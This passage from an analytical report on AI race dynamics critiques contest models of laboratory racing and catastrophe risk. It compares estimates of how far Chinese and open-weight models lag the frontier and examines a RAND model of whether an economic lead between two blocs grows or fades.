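| Contest sensitivity halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the gap. The 91 per cent figure overstates the contest's separate role because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent.

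The share of computing power each laboratory puts into capability research also rises with the number of competitors, from 11 per cent with two laboratories to 50 per cent with three and the 95 per cent limit with four. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace alone, the other two only cut their share to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57 per cent. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common-rule pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, so some of the competition would remain.

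Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so the gain from arriving early stays the same. If all laboratories raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, they would race harder in response, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent.

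### Why the fitted contest is not a measurement

Gan assumes that laboratories race at a certain speed, know how dangerous this is and care only about what they have at the end. Gan then attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the shared hazard do not explain. If a laboratory is actually racing because it thinks the danger is small, needs revenue next quarter or wants to keep China behind, the method would count that as a strong reward for arriving first.

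Gan also did not observe the racing speed. The 50 per cent share, the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk all come from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and says they are not estimates of any laboratory's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. Measuring contest sensitivity would require data on how companies' success changed with the size of their lead, and the paper uses none.

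The table below shows how much the inferred value of a lead depends on the other assumptions. Most of the percentages in the last column, and the sensitivities in the last three rows, are calculated from Gan's formulas.

| Assumption changed | Inferred contest sensitivity (per month) | Chance of winning with a one-year lead over two level rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 55% |
| Laboratories race at 25% research | 0.061 | 51% |
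| Laboratories race at 75% research | 0.082 | 57% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 0.096 | 61% |
| Prize is smaller (W = 0.5) | 0.15 | 75% |
| Prize is larger (W = 0.9) | 0.05 | 48% |
| Catastrophe risk at full speed is 25% | about 0.01 | 36% |

The inferred benefit of a year's lead depends heavily on the assumed danger but only slightly on the assumed racing speed. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, laboratories need a much smaller reward to accept it, and the inferred benefit almost disappears.

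The two rows on the size of the prize show that we cannot separate the size of the advantage from the chance of winning it by looking at racing behaviour alone. We can infer only the product of contest sensitivity and the prize's share of everything at stake from a racing speed, so a modest prize that a lead almost secures produces the same race as a huge prize that a lead barely helps to win.

The 55 per cent figure is also an extrapolation. When all three laboratories race equally, they arrive together and nobody has a lead, so the fit determines only the value of a small initial lead. The value of a full year's lead comes from the logistic curve. The curve also treats every month alike, although half of the capability in Gan's takeoff arrives in the last three of the 18 months.

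No contest sensitivity reproduces the assumed race if the catastrophe risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. Discounting and the shared hazard would then be enough to lead laboratories to choose more than 50 per cent research, so speed would have to lower their chance of winning to bring them back to the assumed race. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, which are below this threshold, but argues that the risk of a takeoff at full speed should be higher than these general estimates.

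The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same risk is then spread over a shorter time, so each extra month with a dangerous system adds more risk. A laboratory at 50 per cent research would do better either to cut research almost to zero or to raise it to the 95 per cent limit. The forecasts of takeoff length that Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months, so a takeoff this short is well within the range that forecasters consider likely.

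Two further limits concern how delay affects safety. There is no fit if a 12-month pause for safety research would leave the catastrophe risk above about 49 per cent (the baseline assumes 40), or if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from using powerful models rather than training stronger ones (the baseline assumes half). Laboratories can still compete when there is no fit. If Gan keeps the sensitivity at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, the laboratories race at the 95 per cent limit.

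### Leads that never produce a winner

A lead can be valuable even if the race has no finish. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms earn profits continuously. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, so the leader earns more for as long as it stays ahead. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and both firms risk losing everything whenever the leader's capability gets ahead of safety research.

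If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, permanent racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, only keeping pace is stable. Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own progress and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the danger is constant once the firms get ahead of safety. If all rates are per year, the danger is intermediate when the hazard rate is between 0.5 and 1.

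Harsher rivalry can unexpectedly let restraint survive at lower levels of danger. If a rival's progress reduces profit at a rate of 1.5 instead of 1, the lower boundary falls to 0.25 because the firms gain less from racing together. The upper boundary stays where it is and racing remains stable over the same range as before, so the firms still have to trust each other to hold back.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because it lets a firm build a lead before its rival can react. If internal models stay hidden for six months and a firm developing safely moves at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. How much this delay matters depends on the level of danger. When danger is low, restraint fails even if rivals detect racing immediately. At intermediate levels, it holds only if they detect racing soon enough,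 and when danger is high, it can hold however long detection takes.

In the leading example of their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a contest function to divide profits between the firms instead of choosing a winner. A company that cares only about average profit values 60 per cent of a prize as much as a 60 per cent chance of all of it, but a government that fears ending up with nothing would much prefer the share. In this model, firms that stop cannot restart, and if each sees immediately when the other has stopped, there is a limit to how far they push the technology. If they find out too slowly, or if each doubts that its rival is rational, both may continue until disaster strikes.

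A firm's chance of winning also depends on how much safety it gives up for speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. Spreading the same total over more firms puts more of it into speed and increases the risk of disaster once AGI arrives. Gan also finds that extra competitors usually make each laboratory race harder, but in that model each new laboratory has its own computing power instead of a share of a fixed total.

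Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is smaller than this, but in larger markets they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical size. Racing is therefore poor evidence that competitors expect to profit from AGI, since they may be racing only because others are.

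### Computing power as a measure of the lead

In *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's thesis, Currie (2026) tries to base some of the parameters on data. The more detailed model in the thesis uses computing power as a stand-in for AI capability because outsiders can estimate it more easily. The model assumes that the follower pays 1.6 times as much as the leader for the same computing power. Currie bases this ratio on the American advantage over China but doesn't show the calculation. Computing power also leaves out algorithms and talent, and a follower that steals the leader's finished AI system needs much less computing power.

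Currie also uses history to estimate the loser's share. In 1980, Japan's GDP per person was about 77 per cent of America's, which suggests that losing the Second World War did not permanently ruin it. Currie therefore sets the loser's disadvantage, which corresponds to W, at 0.3. But Japan was already poorer than the United States before the war, so the 1980 gap doesn't measure the effect of defeat. Japan also took 35 years to reach the 1980 level, and one country's experience under one victor is weak evidence of how a different winner would behave.

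The thesis has no contest function, because its model contains no uncertainty and the leader always wins. The leader invests just enough in capability and safety to persuade the follower to give up. Currie assumes that a country spending 2 per cent of GDP on AI would reach AGI in about seven years. The thesis's formula implies that a follower of equal size, spending the same share at the higher price, would arrive about 16 months later. If we put that head start into the patent-race formula, with an average of seven years to go, the leader wins 59 per cent of the time. Tullock's formula, applied directly to the ratio of 1.6 to 1, gives 62 per cent, and Currie's model gives 100 per cent. All three figures use the same estimate of computing power, so the difference comes entirely from how each method converts a lead into a chance of winning.

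## Measuring how far ahead the leader is now

An analyst has to measure the lead before using any formula to convert it into a chance of winning. Most published measurements are in months. To compute one, the analyst chooses a measure of capability, finds the dates on which the leader and the follower first reached each of several levels, and averages the delays.

### A lag worked out step by step

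Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes scores that suit this method. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table below lists the first Chinese model to match each of three scores set by OpenAI models. The lags are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates as of May 2026.

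| American model | ECI | First Chinese model within 1 point | Lag | First Chinese model to score higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.8 | DeepSeek-R1 update (May 2025) | 5.3 months | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 7.2 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 7.5 months | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9.4 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Qwen 3.6 Plus (March 2026) | 7.8 months | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 8.4 months |
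| Average | | | 6.9 months | | 8.3 months |

At the recent pace of progress, gaining one index point takes less than a month. Counting near misses as matches still shortens the average lag by almost a month and a half, because scores jump with new releases instead of rising steadily. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell 0.8 points short of o3, and the next Chinese model to do better came eight weeks later.

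Epoch AI uses the one-point rule in its comparison of the United States and China, but it averages over days instead of levels. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and counts how long ago the best American model was last no better than it. Since 2023 this lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months, with a mean of 7. The 14-month lag was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch made the comparison before any Chinese model had passed o3, so it is now somewhat old.

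A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, and then drops. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score. By late May, Kimi K2.6 was more than six months behind. The measured lag will therefore be smaller just after a big Chinese release than it was the week before.

### Open models, closed models and the index gap

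Many of the newest figures compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Analysts often treat this as a comparison between Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But for the period from 2023 to late 2025, Epoch found an average lag of three months for open models and seven for Chinese ones. Part of the difference comes from the matching rules, and part probably comes from American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, which count as open but not as Chinese.

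In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these samples. This rule is lenient, because a model that is probably worse can still count as equal. When they instead required the open model to have the higher score, the estimated lag rose to six months.

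The estimated lead in capability depends on which rule is used to measure the lag. At a constant pace of about 15 index points a year, a four-month lag equals 5 points. But Edwards and Emberson directly measured a gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11, or about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At the same pace, 8 points represent 6.4 months of progress, close to the lag under the stricter rule. The 8-point gap is the better measure of the lead in capability, because the four-month figure includes an allowance for statistical uncertainty that is unrelated to the pace of progress.

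The pace of improvement is also an estimate. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. At that slower rate, an 8-point gap would take 16 months to close.

### Looking back and looking forward

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in one field, hacking and cyber defence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a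 32-step network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The same caution applies to every lag in this section. Each lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, but the follower could take much longer than that to reach the leader's current level if the leader has just sped up.

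*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example of the difference. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60, and nobody could yet say when an open model would do the same.

Later cyber results suggest that the jump was hard to match. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of an attack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber-only version of Epoch's index and puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, at the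 upper end of AISI's earlier range.

### Leads between laboratories

The lead changes much faster among individual models. Epoch AI recorded which model had the highest ECI score at each moment. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, Claude 3 Opus and 16 later models had led, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

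Seven weeks is a poor estimate of how long a company leads, because a company often replaces its own model at the top. OpenAI held first place for 194 days with o1-mini and then o1. Epoch's scores imply that OpenAI also led without a break from April to November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn.

The count also includes very small changes, because Epoch treats any higher top score as a change of leader. Gemini 3 Pro held first place for only 23 days before GPT-5.2 beat it by about 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. Epoch says several stays at the top would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. Rapid turnover is good evidence that the top laboratories are close to one another. However, the length of a stay does not measure the size of the lead, because a laboratory could hold first place for months while only slightly ahead.

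### Which way the biases push

Most of the known biases make the leader's advantage look smaller than it is. The largest may come from testing mainly released models. Leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch can score only models with enough public test results. Its list includes an early version of Mythos Preview but gives no score for it. Followers can hold models back too, so the error depends on the difference between their delays. If the leader holds back a finished model for four months and the follower for one, the measured lag is three months too short.

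Public tests also tend to favour followers, because questions leak into training data and laboratories train for the tests they expect buyers to look at. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice, with many companies buying training data aimed at the benchmarks on which they trail. Private tests are a useful check because nobody can train on their questions. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares the two and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that ratio applied to Epoch's four-month figure, the true lag would be nearly eight months, though the post describes its data as imperfect.

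A developer can also make its own model look better by choosing favorable tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts the results that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, ranked it third, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Third place was a strong result, but beating GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests would have suggested a higher rank.

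Saturated tests, on which the best models already answer nearly everything they can, compress the differences between models. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October 2026 that Chinese models were 3 per cent behind American ones, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent figure compares a score of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on a test called LiveBench with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). On the same scores, the DeepSeek model lost 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing when American models first reached 81.1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to measure all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks.

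Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, doesn't distort measurements of what Chinese models can do today, because a skill is useful however the model acquired it. But it does make the measured lag too short as an estimate of how far behind Chinese laboratories would be without the leader's help. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would then be about twice as long.

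Some errors make the follower look worse than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and the LessWrong post notes that poor hosting may lower the scores. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. These errors are probably smaller than the bias from public tests, but no study has measured all of them together.

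### Computing power as another yardstick

Test scores also don't measure how much computing power a developer has. Epoch estimates how many calculations were used to train each model, and the same lag method can be applied to those estimates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than half of the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By this measure it was more than three years behind, even though it is far more capable than GPT-4.

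Training gets more efficient over time, so a lag in computing power greatly overstates the lag in what the models can do. Kimi K2.5 was trained with about 1 per cent of the computation estimated for Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released six months earlier, yet it scored slightly higher on the ECI. Epoch labels the computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative" because the models' developers don't publish them.

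Training estimates may also become less informative. Qian cites calculations by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that the later stages of training used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55 per cent by late 2026. Over the same period, the share used for the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, would fall from 67 to 7 per cent. An estimate based on a model's size and the amount of text it first learned from would miss most of the later training.

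The total stock of chips affects the race in ways that don't show up in a single training run. Qian considers the shortage of advanced chips and memory the main limit on Chinese AI, and writes that China's abundant electricity cannot make up for it. The shortage leaves Chinese researchers less free to try new ideas, which could slow the next model without affecting the current one's score.

It also limits how widely a country can use a model it already has. One recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The article covers a study by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox. In that study, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Lower prices help the follower,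 however. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the same budget buys about 70 times as many attempts with the weaker model.

### Why published claims about China differ

The estimates below all date from 2026 except Epoch's comparison of countries, which uses data up to late 2025, and Barry's, which is undated.

| Who | What they compared | Lag | Basis |
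|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule | ECI, January to May |
| Epoch AI | China and the United States | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | ECI, since 2023 |
| AISI | Open and closed models | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tests |
| Barry | Open and closed models | 6 to 7 months | Cyber version of the ECI |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models | 4.4 months | Length of tasks completed |
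| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | China and the United States | 3 per cent | LiveBench scores |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they test different skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly on which open models trailed by about seven months, although they trailed by four on the general index at about the same time. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks, in hours of human work, that models can complete half the time. Mozilla also found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in about 11 months, so the 4.4-month estimate applies only to the time it was made. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called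 the study partly advocacy, so its choices are worth checking, though its result agrees with Epoch's.

Analysts also measure the lag of different followers, and it will usually be longer for one company's flagship than for a whole country. Inc. Russia reports that the American standards agency NIST put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. Epoch's four-month estimate is for the best open model on each day, and V4 Pro was not the strongest open model in AISI's tests.

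The claims that are hardest to compare are those that do not measure the current lag in months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) contrasts David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months with Stanford University's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. Both could be true, because a follower's models can arrive months later and be only slightly worse. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months, but this is a forecast of what chip controls and a crackdown on distillation might do, so it does not contradict a current lag of four or seven months.

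Most of these measurements show a lag of four to eight months for current public models. Which figure to use depends on the decision. A hospital preparing for attacks by anyone who can download a capable model needs the open-weight cyber figure. A government estimating its chance of reaching AGI first needs the gap between the best systems inside each country's laboratories, which none of these studies measured.

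## Whether a lead grows or fades: an economic model of two blocs

A lag of a few months matters little if the follower keeps catching up, but it could decide the race if the gap widens by itself. In a peer-reviewed RAND study from February 2026, Sytsma uses an economic model to work out when each outcome occurs. The model compares a leading and a following bloc over 20 years, in a world where AI can do any work people can.

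### The gaps and what moves them

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in labour productivity, whether a person or an AI does the work. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in labour per person, counting AI workers. The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means 100 times as much.

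These gaps determine the income gap, Δy. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, Δy is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. A leader with twice the technology and twice the labour then has four times the follower's income per person. If investment responds slowly, the income gap starts at 70 per cent of that size on the logarithmic scale and reaches the full size as the leader builds up capital.

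In Sytsma's equations, written here with a prime for the yearly rate of change, the gaps move as follows:

Δx′ = φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)

Δz′ = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δh′ = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which widens the gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. It comes from outside the model, for example from better research organisations or lighter regulation. The three λ terms describe how each gap affects its own growth. λx is negative if technology spreads to the follower and closes the gap, and positive if better technology helps the leader improve it further by enough to outweigh that spread.

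The remaining terms link the gaps. Learning by doing, β, is how much the leader's technology improves because it uses more AI. It depends on the smaller of Δz and Δh because a bloc learns only from the AI it can run. The term ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The term τ slows deployment when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and μ is how much of a higher income turns into faster hardware growth.

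### How use can widen a gap that diffusion would close

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is plentiful, and both λx and λz are negative, so each gap would close if nothing else affected it. The leader can still pull away if using AI improves its technology and better technology leads it to use more AI.

To find the condition, we can ask what technology gap a given deployment gap would sustain. The technology gap holds steady when learning exactly offsets diffusion, which happens when Δx = βΔz/|λx|. Putting this into the deployment equation gives

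Δz′ = (βρ/|λx| − |λz|)Δz.

The deployment gap grows if the bracket is positive, and the technology gap grows with it. Since λx and λz are both negative, their product is positive, and the condition becomes

βρ > λxλz.

A full analysis in which both gaps move at once gives the same condition. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

The condition is easy to meet. If the technology gap would halve in about five years (λx = −0.14) and the deployment gap in about four (λz = −0.17), β and ρ need to be only about 0.16 each. A β of 0.16 means that a leader with twice the follower's deployment gains roughly 12 per cent a year in technology from the extra experience. If λx is positive, the gap widens whatever the values of β and ρ, even if use and technology are not linked, because λz is always negative in Sytsma's simulations and the product λxλz is therefore negative.

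### Turning income into hardware

Plentiful hardware is a strong assumption, because the leader's use of AI would eventually run into a shortage of chips or power. Learning then depends on the hardware gap, and the leader has to buy its way forward. It earns more, spends part of the extra income on hardware, runs more AI and learns from it. With fast investment, this loop widens the gap if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

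The right-hand side again contains the forces that close the gaps, except that reinvestment offsets some of the natural decline in the hardware lead.

Whether a lead lasts depends heavily on how much the leader invests. Suppose that λx is −0.15 and λh is −0.20. For reinvestment to sustain the lead, β has to exceed 0.15 if μ is 0.1, 0.45 if μ is 0.05, and 2.85 if μ is 0.01. The last figure is nearly three times the highest β in the simulations. Sytsma matches a μ of 0.1 to spending about 10 per cent of GDP on AI infrastructure, which he or she compares to wartime mobilisation, and the lowest μ, 0.003, to roughly the level of worldwide cloud spending in late 2025. In this example, reinvestment would not sustain a lead at spending close to the 2025 level.

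A shortage of hardware can also turn a growing gap into a shrinking one. One of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "stable gap", has all three λ terms at −0.15, a β of 0.2, a ρ of 0.4 and a μ of 0.05. The gaps would eventually grow by about 13 per cent a year if hardware were unlimited, but they shrink by about 2 per cent a year when hardware is the limit. This decline is slow enough that the leader is still ahead after two decades.

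Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap in both situations, but it does not change which lead eventually grows and which fades.

### Where the numbers come from

Sytsma had evidence for some of these parameters and none for others, and chose wide ranges to allow for the uncertainty.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technology self-feedback (λx) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Low end from how fast research knowledge loses value, high end from estimates of how much AI could speed up AI research |
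| Deployment self-feedback (λz) | −0.36 to −0.09 | How fast people adopted smartphones |
| Hardware self-feedback (λh) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| Reinvestment (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending of 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP |
| Learning by doing (β) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of technology on use (ρ) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Hardware shortage (τ) | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
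| Head start (φ, ξ, ψ) | 0 to 1 each | Chosen to include extreme cases |

Even the better-supported rows rest on indirect evidence. The smartphone figure, four years for adoption to rise from 10 to 50 per cent, measures how quickly a population took up a product, whereas λz is the rate at which one bloc catches up with another. Construction times are a similarly rough guide to how long a hardware lead would last.

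The head starts can also be very large. If each of the three rates takes its average value of 0.5 for two years, the leader ends up about 2.7 times ahead in both technology and deployment, before any of the feedback in the model. With fast investment, its income per person is by then more than seven times the follower's. The lag of several months between today's American and Chinese AI models suggests a much smaller advantage, since those models have not yet produced any comparable difference in income.

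### What happened in 4,000 simulated races

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of head start and investment speed, drawing the parameters uniformly at random from their ranges. A run counts as divergent if its parameters make gaps grow. Sytsma separately counts the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's would have to grow about 26 per cent a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio.

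| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
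| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Just over half of the runs (2,024) reached a 100-fold gap. λx was positive in 1,942 of them. The hardware loop drove 80 of the other 82, and the development flywheel drove two. The median time to reach that gap was about 10 years when λx was positive and 14.5 years when it was not, according to Sytsma's own summary of the study.

The middle column shows that a growing gap can still be small. In these runs, about 28 per cent of the total, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower after 20 years. By Sytsma's definition, an economic advantage is decisive only if the follower cannot restore the balance, and it is doubtful that a 30 per cent difference in income would prevent that.

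Small differences between rows are not meaningful, because with 500 runs per row, a share near 50 per cent has a standard error of about two points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about three. With slow investment, for instance, the rise from 44.8 to 45.6 per cent when the head start doubles from 6 to 12 months is well within the noise. The rise from 45.8 to 62.0 per cent between the shortest and longest head starts with fast investment is far too large to be chance, and so is the overall difference between fast and slow investment.

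### One parameter produces most of the result

Sytsma concludes from these runs that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". But the share of runs that end in extreme dominance depends mainly on the range chosen for λx.

The simulation draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of draws, or about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, are positive. A positive λx makes the gap grow by construction. Roughly 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the remaining 1,500. Half of all runs ended in extreme dominance mostly because so many of the draws were positive.

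The share of runs in which the gap closes also follows from the ranges. When hardware is the limit, about 47 per cent of the combinations with a negative λx meet the condition for the hardware loop. Adding these to the 62.5 per cent with a positive λx gives 80 per cent that diverge and 20 per cent that converge, very close to the simulated figures. Neither condition includes the length of the head start, which explains why it has no visible effect on the share of gaps that close.

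An analyst with different views about λx can reweight the results. If we change only the probability that λx is positive, the share of simulation runs reaching 100-fold changes as follows.

| Probability that λx is positive | Share reaching a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 90% | 71% |

The size of λx matters too. If the range ended at 0.10 instead of 0.50, a quarter of draws would be positive, but none would exceed 0.10. The share of draws in which the lead reaches 100-fold would be below about 24 per cent, because a small positive λx often widens the lead too slowly to reach that level in 20 years. A leader that starts 65 per cent ahead in technology would need 22 years to get 100 times ahead through a λx of 0.1 alone, but about seven through a λx of 0.3.

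Sytsma tested how sensitive the results are to several other choices. Lowering capital's share of income from 30 to 10 per cent changes the share of divergent runs by less than a percentage point, and lowering the threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold adds about one point. Varying the parameters of the illustrative cases by 20 per cent almost never changes the type of outcome. None of these checks varies the range of λx, so they cannot support the claim that extreme dominance is likely.

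The simulations show how much the outcome depends on λx within this model. Dominance is possible without a positive λx, but it was rare even with generous ranges for learning and investment. The study says that it is neither a forecast nor a claim that intelligence explosions are likely. To estimate the probability of dominance from the simulations, we would first need evidence about how likely λx is to be positive.

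The development flywheel hardly ever produces a 100-fold gap because deployment runs into the hardware limit first. Sytsma instead attributes the flywheel's rarity to the narrow set of conditions it requires, but about 86 per cent of the possible draws with a negative λx satisfy βρ > λxλz. If hardware turned out to be much less of a constraint than the model assumes, the flywheel would be far more important.

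### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's technology, learning and investment in hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits the leader's access to other markets, for instance through technical standards and procurement rules, so that its AI spreads less widely. The simulation applied each policy to the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap without it.

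| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, λx positive | 100-fold gap avoided, λx negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years when λx was positive and 6.9 years when λx was negative. The last column is based on only about 80 runs, so the difference between medium and strong containment is only about four runs. But the difference between denial and containment is much too large to be due to chance.

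The policies do poorly when λx is positive partly because Sytsma assumed they would have weak effects. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50. A leader with a λx of 0.30 still has 0.24 after strong denial, and its technological lead keeps growing. Containment does not change λx at all. A policy that stopped AI from speeding up the leader's research would do much better, and nothing in the model implies that such a policy is impossible.

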